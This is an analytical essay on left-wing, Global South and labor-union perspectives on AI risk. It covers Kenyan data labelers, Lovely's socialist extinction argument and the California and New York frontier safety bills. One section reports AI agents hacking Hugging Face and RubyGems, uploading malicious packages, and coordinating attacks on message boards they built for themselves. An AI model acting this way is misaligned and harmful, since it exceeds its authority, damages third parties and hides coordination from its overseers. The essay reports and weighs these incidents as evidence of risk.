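Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, is concerned with what technology companies already take. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argues that corporations drive algorithmic colonialism, as governments drove traditional colonialism, and that they treat human behavior as "raw material free for the taking". In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa, partly from satellite images, and presented this as humanitarian aid. Lenders judge borrowers by their browsing history and location. Nigeria imports 90 percent of the software it uses, and Birhane thinks this holds back local products. She says she is not rejecting AI in general, and cites a model, developed by a Kenyan researcher and her team, that diagnoses early disease in cassava plants.

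Mohamed and colleagues add that companies use poorer countries as testing grounds. They use the term "ethics dumping" for exporting practices that the law or public opinion would prevent at home. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, which tried out its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They say the company intended to use the tools later in American and British elections. This fits the Nigerian case better than the Kenyan one, since the Brexit referendum and Trump's first victory came in 2016. A company that wanted to test a hazardous AI system away from regulators would have the same incentive.

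The argument about minerals is less precise, because it applies to the electronics industry in general more than to frontier AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and a large share of its tantalum. Cobalt goes into rechargeable batteries and tantalum into electronic components, and phones and electric cars also use these metals.

The argument about labor has a well-documented example. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for *TIME*, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI hired the San Francisco outsourcing firm Sama in late 2021 to label passages of text. The labels would train a filter to catch violent, hateful and sexual material before it reached ChatGPT's users. About three dozen workers in Kenya read the passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

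OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Most had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for the explicit material. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. The higher figure allows just over two minutes for each, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed much of this, saying that the quota was 70 passages, the top wage was $3.74 an hour, and therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

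Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate project, and said that OpenAI's later instructions referred to illegal categories. OpenAI replied that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. The workers no longer had to handle the material, but most moved to work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One said they had told managers that the job was "a way to provide for our families".

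The labeling in this case was safety work, so it does not fit the usual contrast between AI safety and present harms. OpenAI made its product safer for users by paying people less than $2 an hour to read very disturbing text from the internet. Anyone who wants companies to spend more on safety should also ask who will do the work and on what terms.

In July 2023 four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama and its treatment of the people who had worked on ChatGPT. Most of the litigation concerns other Sama employees, who moderated content for Facebook. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's earlier reporting on these moderators with leading to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionize. In another case, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation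 claims* that 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million. One of them accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not conform.

In April 2026 Sama said it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors reported by Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. A contractor without assets cannot pay damages, so whether courts will hold the client liable matters even more to former workers. Kenyan data workers have also formed the Data Labelers Association. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes it as fighting back against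 low pay for training and moderating AI.

### Southern researchers and governments on catastrophic risk

Some researchers in the Global South work on catastrophic AI risk themselves. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, led by the Kenyan lawyer Cecil Abungu, supports African researchers in AI safety and governance. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan start from the danger that misaligned AI could do serious damage worldwide, and object that most proposals for preventing this concern only the United States, China and Europe. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of Southern countries, could have real influence, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because such countries have helped shape international rules.

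These researchers share the decolonial complaint about exclusion but conclude that the South should take part in governing the danger. It is less clear how much leverage the South has. AI companies need data workers, but Sama's layoffs show how quickly a client can take its business away from any one group of them.

Southern governments have acknowledged catastrophic risk without putting it first. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda backed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes a year later. In 2025 and 2026, these governments talked more about access to the technology and a say in its rules. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July, the leaders of the BRICS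 group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, called for the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI. The General Assembly agreed in August to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. In February 2026, India hosted the first summit in the Bletchley series to be held in the Global South, under the motto "People, Planet, Progress".

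A government that wants its own AI industry has reason to distrust a pause. If development stopped, American and Chinese companies would still have the most capable models, and other countries would depend on them. India has refused for decades to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five states keep their weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. An agreement to limit AI could meet the same objection unless it gave poorer countries a share in existing systems and a vote on when to lift the limits.

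Governments do not always side with their own workers, though. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side. The case she discusses concerns Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor. In 2021, during the Tigray war, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son and two other petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war, and the case was due back in court on November 12, 2026. If they are right, software designed for another purpose contributed to his death. People who worry about misalignment expect this kind of failure on a far larger scale.

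## The socialist case for taking extinction risk seriously

If the petitioners against Meta are right, its algorithms amplified hatred because the company earns its money from attention. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, thinks the same kind of commercial pressure could end in human extinction. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of *Jacobin*'s winter issue, Lovely (2024) complained that socialists discussed AI's effects on jobs and discrimination but were "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that it could kill everyone. He ended by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity". According to his *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he spent five months on the piece and consulted about three dozen people.

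The essay is journalism and never lays out its argument formally, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies are racing one another for profit.
2. They are trying to build AGI, which would free capital from its dependence on workers.
3. Competition punishes a company that slows down to make its systems safe.
4. A system built under these conditions may escape human control.
5. Socialists therefore have their own reason to intervene.

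The conclusion also requires the moral premise that owners have no right to endanger people who never consented. Lovely supplies this premise when he accuses the companies of "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear", and few socialists would dispute it.

The argument gives socialists a reason to intervene even if they think an AI could never escape control, but much less of one if they think AGI is impossible. If a company builds AGI that does exactly what its owners want, most workers lose their bargaining power. If the system does not do what its owners want, everyone is in danger, including the owners.

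### Profit and other motives

There is plenty of evidence for a race. By the time Lovely wrote, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's market value had risen by nearly $1 trillion in the year after ChatGPT's release. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while only about 400 people were working full time on AI safety, according to a September 2022 estimate. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and stock awards.

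Some AI executives seem not to care much about money. A developer at a leading company told Lovely that its leaders expect AI to make money unnecessary and pursue profit mainly to attract funding, but that investors then press them for profit. This answers the objection well, because the premise is about how companies behave, not what their founders want.

But Lovely also quotes people with stranger motives. The Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has said that people "should not resist succession" by machines. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, describes technologists who would risk everyone's life for a chance to live forever. People like this might keep building AI in a state laboratory or with donated money, so profit explains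 the size and speed of the race better than its origins.

### The Obsoleting Machine

The claim about workers is the most distinctively socialist premise, and Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) makes it central. He thinks the term "AGI" misleads people into imagining a new kind of mind, and prefers to describe it as a new kind of machine, "one that doesn't make products or services, but produces labor itself". In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, Lovely calls the effort to build this "Obsoleting Machine" the largest project in history. Tractors and looms let owners replace some labor with capital, but owners still needed people, who take years to raise and train. The Obsoleting Machine would remove that limit. This ambition is explicit in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

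Workers can bargain with employers, and sometimes with governments, because they can refuse to work. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that a perfectly efficient market economy would have no people in it, since "humans are just very inefficient creatures for making money". She thought that if people do well in such a world, it will be because they started out with power and shaped the system to suit them. In the This Is Hell! interview *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely called what happens to the surplus a political question. OpenAI had pledged to give its nonprofit any return above a hundred times what investors put in, but he pointed out that nothing ensured it would share the money with the world.

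Other left-wing writers doubt that employers are heading this way. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) argues that employers use AI as they have used machines since the Industrial Revolution, to degrade labor, mainly by breaking skilled jobs into simpler ones. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* adds that companies use the threat of replacement to impose lower pay and harder work. Some companies that claimed to have replaced their workers later quietly rehired them or took on gig workers. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, describes a case that fits this account rather well. The reviewer's friend, a software engineer, dreads hearing colleagues ask why he doesn't just give a problem to Claude. He still has his job, but they no longer treat him as an authority.

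These objections describe systems that can do part of a job, whereas Lovely is worried about systems that could do nearly all of it. His case that they are coming rests partly on how much companies are spending on AI. This is weak evidence, since Meta also spent heavily on its failed "metaverse". The trend in AI's abilities is better evidence. Lovely dates the present era of AI to 2012 and compares the technology to a child born that year, who could barely form a sentence at six but wrote passable computer code at twelve. He asks what jobs will be left for such children when they finish college in 2034. The comparison is vivid, but AI's progress may not continue.

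OpenAI's definition doesn't fully support the premise, because it covers only "most" work. If machines did 90 percent of the work, capital would still depend on the people who did the rest, and the electricians who wire data centers might gain bargaining power for a while. Capital would stop depending on workers only if machines could do almost everything, including physical work.

### What competition does to caution

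Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has said that cutting corners on safety largely drives AI development, and that under such pressure a company's intentions hardly matter. Google is Lovely's best example. Alarmed by OpenAI's success, it declared a "code red", reconsidered how much risk it would accept and released its chatbot Bard over the opposition of staff. Employees had called Bard "a pathological liar". An unreliable chatbot is far from a catastrophe, but even one of the world's richest companies lowered its standards because a rival had moved first.

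Some kinds of caution help companies compete, though. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent such failures. Lovely's book accounts for this better than his article did. He describes an "Alignment Polycrisis" with four layers. The technical layer is getting machines to do what people want, and the normative layer is wanting the right things. The economic layer is that unregulated competitors will do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best". The geopolitical layer is that fear of foreign rivals speeds up the race.

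A company that does only as much alignment work as helps it compete may do far too little. Suppose a safety test costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion in expected damage, of which only $50 million would fall on the company. The test is well worth running, but the company would lose $50 million by running it, and its rivals would gain time. These figures are invented, but economists would recognize the problem as an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others. They would add that governments deal with externalities through liability and regulation without abolishing private ownership, so a liberal could accept this premise as easily as a socialist.

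Abolishing private ownership would not end rivalry between states either. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. In 2023 Lovely could answer the objection about China by citing an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner and two political scientists. Chinese researchers had told the three that China's language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. The article argued that if the United States slowed down alone, China would probably slow down too, because its laboratories relied on foreign research. China is now only months behind, which makes it harder to argue that one country should slow down alone and makes an agreement between the two more important.

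### Whether a system could escape

In early 2024, the premise that AI systems would become more autonomous had the least evidence behind it. Several skeptics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, told Lovely they had seen no convincing sign of this happening. He replied that companies were working hard to make their systems more autonomous because autonomous systems would be worth a lot of money.

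In Lovely's scenario, a model can do most of a person's work for a few dollars a day. Every copy is profitable, so its owner makes more. There could soon be billions of digital workers, some of them designing better AI, even if no single machine is superhuman. Lovely answers the usual objection, that people could just unplug the AI, by arguing that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Its owners might use lawyers and lobbyists to keep it running until it was too late, whereas in most accounts of loss of control the AI itself prevents people from switching it off.

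David Futrelle's September 2026 essay in *The Nation* draws on evidence that Lovely did not have. It compares that summer's reports of break-ins by AI agents to a cockroach in an apartment, which usually means there are more. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic admitted to four break-ins by its own agents and Meta to one. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, while OpenAI called their actions "benign". Futrelle also describes a 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that the agents had planned the Hugging Face attack on message boards they built for themselves. He attributes the attack to a swarm of some 1,200 agents, but that is the number METR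 found communicating on the boards, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Cotra, who helped write the report, said that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant it as an impression, and nobody knows how to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover. Breaking into a website does not show that agents could keep control of anything once people tried to stop them, which the extinction scenario requires. Futrelle has strong evidence that companies can lose control of their agents but weak evidence that the loss could become permanent.

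### Wolves and witnesses

Leigh Phillips concedes to the people he is answering that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that many predicted disasters never came, including overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, self-replicating "grey goo" and black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider. He argues that false alarms make people slow to respond to a real one, so they should be ready to change their minds when new facts appear. Y2K is an odd example because the bug was real and programmers spent years fixing it, and a disaster that people worked to prevent can look like a false alarm afterward.

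According to the "criti-hype" thesis, warnings about AI are advertising, so Phillips cites sources with nothing to sell. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of systemic risk to the banks' infrastructure. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency, has shifted its attention from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Both examples support Phillips's more modest claim that the skeptics underrate the danger, but neither is evidence of extinction risk. Bailey was talking about banks, and the institute's new priorities may reflect what ministers wanted as well as what its tests found.

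Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the same fable against the whistleblowers. He writes that Jacob Coxon gave few details and no evidence, and that journalists repeated round percentages without asking where they came from. This is fair criticism of the percentages, but it doesn't affect the argument from the break-ins, because they targeted other companies' computers and outsiders have investigated them.

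### A product its makers fear

The *Current Affairs* essay *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states its argument in its title. The "if" makes it an argument about what the makers believe.

Suppose a company's leaders say their product has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If they are right, nobody should let them continue. If they sincerely believe it but are wrong, they are still willing to take a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Someone who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun into a crowd should not have a gun, even if it turns out to be empty. If they don't believe it, they are lying to the public about a threat to everyone's life. So even a reader who considers extinction a fantasy can conclude that these people should not be in charge. Yoshua Bengio, who does take the risk seriously, reached a similar view. He told Lovely that people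 who welcome humanity's replacement were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that building AI that was self-interested and could overpower people should be a crime.

Other critics of the industry also try to make their case independent of forecasts. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix treats hype as technical exaggeration and argues that eliminating it would solve hardly any problems, because the political projects behind AI would remain.

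A reader who doubts extinction, however, can conclude from the argument only that these owners are unfit, which is less than the title claims. That reader might want to give the technology to someone else instead of getting rid of it. The argument also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about the risk. In January 2023 Sam Altman described his worst case as "lights out for all of us". Four months later, answering a similar question under oath in the Senate, he did not mention extinction, and by November he said he didn't think it would happen. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, took a position that suits companies even better when he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." A law that applied only to companies that acknowledged the risk would soon apply to none, so it would have to depend on what the systems can do.

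### Borrowing the industry's forecasts

Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin suggests an objection to the whole argument, that a socialist who warns of an Obsoleting Machine seems to accept the industry's view of its own importance. This objection applies only partly to Lovely's use of OpenAI's charter, which is good evidence of what OpenAI wants to build but no evidence that it can.

Lovely answered an earlier version of the charge by looking at who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Most of the nearly 700 signers were academics. Only one signer, Dustin Moskovitz of the software firm Asana, ran a publicly traded company, and nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed. Microsoft helped lobby to exclude models like ChatGPT from the European Union's AI law. This shows that most of the technology industry was not promoting extinction talk in 2023. But the heads of the leading AI companies did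 sign, and they are the sellers Seymour has in mind.

Lovely discloses his own ties to effective altruism, the movement that promoted the warning. He once volunteered as a local organizer, and one of the movement's funds gave him a grant for his work at a news site covering New York politics. A reader might want a second source for his judgments about who is credible, though these ties don't make his reporting wrong.

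Academic opinion is harder to interpret than either side suggests. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. But when he asked Bengio what share of the field paid attention to the question, Bengio guessed that it had risen from 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent. If both figures are roughly right, most researchers who gave such high estimates did nothing about the risk, which suggests that they had not thought hard about their answers.

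Historical examples are not much help either, because they are easy to find on both sides. Lovely recalls that 69 days before the Wright brothers flew, *The New York Times* predicted that a flying machine might take a million years or more, while Phillips lists predicted apocalypses that never happened.

The argument needs only a serious possibility that the companies will succeed, not a confident forecast. It is compatible with saying that today's systems are often unreliable, and socialists who make it should say so, or they will encourage the misplaced trust in AI that Branko Marcetic criticizes in Jacobin. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* criticizes "debunkers" for the opposite error of treating AI as pure hype, and says that some of them do so because they are tired of hearing about it.

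### The reformer and his allies

*Obsolete* describes three camps in the debate. "Worriers" think that AGI is possible and probably catastrophic, "accelerationists" agree that it is possible but want it as soon as possible, and "critics", such as Emily Bender, doubt that it is possible and tend to dismiss talk of it as hype. Lovely belongs to a fourth camp, the "reformers", and Jacobin's reviewer thinks he answers the other three very successfully in most cases. The review quotes his view that AI's present harms and its potential catastrophes have the same causes: "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". These would explain both chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves and an AGI that threatens national security.

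This is plausible where companies rush out a product. It explains less about a wrongful arrest, where the police chose to trust a poor match. Problems with the same cause also don't always have the same remedy. A court can punish a company after its chatbot has contributed to a child's death, and the punishment may protect other children, but nobody could sue after an extinction.

Lovely also wants more than the word "reformer" suggests. He writes that he long looked for proposals that would not make him seem naive, such as building "a pause button", but then decided that only stopping the project would avoid the dangers he had described. The Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan toward arms control, persuaded him that this was achievable. On September 10, 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, he published a piece in *The Guardian* calling for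 AI to be shut down.

A movement to stop AI would include people whom socialists usually oppose. Elon Musk joined unions such as the Service Employees International Union in backing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen opposed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has agreed about AI with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) mock such "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" and think policymakers who join them have fallen for Big Tech's own story.

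But the critics have embarrassing allies too. Every position on AI does, so having them doesn't refute a position. The critics agree with accelerationists like Andreessen that hypothetical threats should not determine present policy. When Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Lovely that extinction talk was a way to prevent meaningful action now, he noted that LeCun and another senior industry scientist, Andrew Ng, seemed to agree.

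A better reason to worry about allies is that they may decide what the movement achieves. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Lovely reports that policy researchers concerned about extinction probably played a part. Socialists who joined the cause to restrain companies could end up helping to start a technological cold war. They can still support a bill alongside Bannon, provided they check what it contains. Phillips wants the left to rely mainly on its own strength, with organized labor and state regulation closing in on the companies in a "pincer movement".

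### Capitalism as the real existential risk

Some socialists reply that capitalism is already a dangerous, uncontrollable system. Lovely has heard friends call it "the real misaligned superintelligence", and he answers that this is "not exactly reassuring". The AI Objectives Institute, a research laboratory, takes the comparison seriously and studies markets and AI as two kinds of system that pursue a goal at the expense of everything else. Lovely gives the example of ExxonMobil. Its scientists had established by 1977 that its product was warming the planet, but the company lied about this and kept drilling.

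In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that the worst danger comes from AI working as intended. He thinks it will concentrate capital and gradually corrode liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly, even while it makes people materially better off. A permanent loss of self-government could count as an existential catastrophe under the broader definitions, which don't require extinction.

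If capitalism makes companies reckless, they will be reckless with AI too, so blaming capitalism gives socialists no reason to ignore AI. That would be justified only if ending capitalism would remove the danger and could happen in time. But a state laboratory could also lose control of its models, and hardly anyone expects capitalism to end within the ten years that Evan Hubinger's estimate covers.

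The comparison also omits the fact that corporations consist of people, which has so far limited what they can do. Employees can strike, leak documents, testify or resign, as Coxon did. Markus Anderljung of the think tank GovAI told Lovely that anyone who worries about capitalism now should worry more about an economy run largely by AI systems trained to maximize profit. If such systems did the work of a company's staff, its owners could pursue a dangerous project without anyone else's consent.

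## Labor unions and frontier AI safety laws

American unions have endorsed several laws on the most dangerous AI systems but have focused most of their own effort on jobs. They would be natural leaders of the campaign for such laws, because employees who can strike, leak documents or resign have so far limited what AI companies can do, and unions exist to organize that kind of refusal.

Legislators have proposed two kinds of AI law. Workplace laws govern how employers use AI, such as whether they must disclose that it led to layoffs, how closely they may monitor staff, and whether software may discipline or fire people. A warehouse that fires slow workers by algorithm would fall under only these laws. Frontier safety laws govern the companies that build the most capable models, and may require them to test their models, report dangerous incidents, and refrain from retaliating against employees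 who raise concerns. These laws would apply to a laboratory that loses control of a model during testing, even if nobody's job changes.

### Where unions put their effort

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published a "workers first" agenda for AI in October 2025. Its eight priorities included collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, training, copyright, and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology. The federation also asked for transparency and accountability, but none of the eight priorities addressed people losing control of AI systems. Its Tech Institute has worked with the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-aligned think tank, on a series of briefs about federal policy. The first covers unemployment insurance. The second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need "countervailing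 power" as employers adopt AI.

State unions have similar priorities. In its summary of the 2025 legislative session, CSEA (2025), a union of public employees in New York, highlighted a bill to protect the staff of local governments, school districts and the state university from displacement by AI. In its *Legislative Alert*, the New York State AFL-CIO (2026) backs a bill that would require employers with fifty or more workers to report annually on how AI affects their workforce. Mario Cilento, the federation's president, argues there that policymakers can't decide what to regulate because they know too little about what employers are doing. Supporters of frontier safety laws make the same argument about AI laboratories.

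In February 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions called AI "the biggest existential threat facing working Americans today", according to CalMatters' *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance* (2026), but it meant the threat to their jobs. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, came closer to the concern about humanity's survival in 2024, when it said that nobody should introduce a technology without "extreme caution and careful consideration of its long-term impact on humanity". Taken literally, that rule is stricter than any an American legislature has adopted, but it was one sentence in a statement celebrating two bills about performers' likenesses. It falls far short of endorsing a pause or the ban on superintelligence in the bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

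The table lists the main measures. Gavin Newsom is the governor of California and Kathy Hochul the governor of New York.

| Measure | Kind | Union position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Frontier safety | Five unions and federations in favor | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AB 2602 (California) | Workplace | A SAG-AFTRA priority | Newsom signed it in September 2024 |
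| SB 53 (California) | Frontier safety | Three in favor, none against | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| SB 7 (California) | Workplace | Broad union campaign in favor | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier safety | Little visible involvement | Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a weaker version in March 2026 |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (federal) | Preemption | AFL-CIO and 32 national unions against | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |

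### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have been the strictest AI safety law in the country. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, roughly ten times the computing power used for any model that existed when he proposed it. According to *SB 1047*, a 2024 California State Assembly committee analysis, developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would check on them from 2028. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the machines training such a model. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. Later amendments softened some of these provisions.

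SEIU California, which represents service and public employees, was the only union on the list of supporters at that stage. Most of the others were AI safety groups, nonprofits and small technology companies. More unions joined over the summer. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), released on the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action named as supporters SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the UFCW, which organizes grocery workers. The committee's analysis listed no unions among the opponents.

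SAG-AFTRA explained its position on SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom, which Garrison Lovely obtained for The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). The union mentioned the bill's safeguards against attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It then wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", and gave as examples deepfake pornography of its members and the theft of their likenesses, neither of which the bill would have addressed. It called the bill "a measured first step" toward protecting its members and the public.

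Actors made this argument because they had seen what companies did with their faces when no law stopped them, and did not expect the same companies to be more careful with something worse. The president of the National Organization for Women, which also supported the bill, told Lovely she saw it as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Neither group's support depended on a view about when superintelligence might arrive.

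But the union cared more about its own bill, AB 2602, which limited contracts that let a studio use a digital replica of a performer. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) quotes the union's chief negotiator calling the bill "one of our top legislative priorities". Newsom signed it on September 17, 2024, together with a similar bill about dead performers. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, saying the problem was urgent but any rules had to rest on empirical evidence.

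### SB 53 and the "No Robo Bosses" bill

Wiener returned in 2025 with a much milder bill. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The threshold for catastrophic risk was more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill did not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models. Its full duties applied only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation was less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

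The committee counted 48 organizations in support and eight, all business groups, against. Three of the supporters were labor bodies: the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the state's District Council of Iron Workers. SAG-AFTRA and the UFCW, which had backed SB 1047, were not on the list, perhaps because the state federation's support seemed enough for a weaker bill. The analysis does not give the three labor bodies' reasons, but one provision may have appealed to SEIU. An earlier analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), notes that CalCompute's planners had to recommend ways to give priority to the existing public workforce, which includes many SEIU members.

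Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Four days later, unions sent him a letter about SB 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them, and would have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire anyone. The letter, published by the digital rights group EFF (2025), was signed by officials representing workers including teachers, nurses, firefighters, stagehands, school employees, state university staff and communications workers. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools.

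In 2024 the governor signed the workplace bill, AB 2602, and vetoed the frontier bill. In 2025 he did the reverse, signing SB 53 and vetoing SB 7. The number of companies affected may explain this better than the kind of danger. AB 2602 mainly affected studios, and SB 53 affected a handful of AI developers that already did much of what it required, while SB 7 applied to employers across the state. This also helps explain how unions divide their time, since a rule about automated firing has far more opponents than a rule about frontier models, and nobody else will fight for it if unions don't.

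A year later, in the days before Labor Day, unions were again asking Newsom to sign bills on AI at work, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history to California's bills, but within a single law. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the final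 version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

New York's law is still somewhat stronger than California's. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and developers will pay for a new state office to enforce the rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). In that statement, the bill's sponsors complain about the millions that technology lobbyists and investors spent against them, but they do not thank any union.

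State legislators linked the RAISE Act to labor's concerns. In 2025, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and others announced a package of AI bills that included both the act and proposals on jobs. According to the New York State Senate, one of these proposals would make some businesses assess the effects of the AI they use, and another would exclude productions that displace employees with AI from the legal definition of a qualified film. New York State AFL-CIO's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) describes the RAISE Act under the heading of responsible AI, directly after a law to prevent AI layoffs in government. But it explains what the act requires without claiming credit for it, and the rest of the report is about wages, construction, pensions and workplace violence.

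The federation speaks more readily about bills that affect its members' work. The New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* lists it as a supporter of the NY FAIR News Act, along with SAG-AFTRA, the NewsGuild, the Writers Guild and several other unions. Journalists have an interest in readers knowing which articles a machine wrote. Among New York workers, only employees of AI companies had a similar stake in the RAISE Act, and few of them belong to unions.

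### Preemption

Many unions joined the debate over frontier AI when Congress considered preempting state AI laws, because preemption threatened both worker protection laws and frontier safety laws. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO and 32 national unions wrote to senators asking them to remove the provision, because it would override state laws that protected workers and prevent new ones. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

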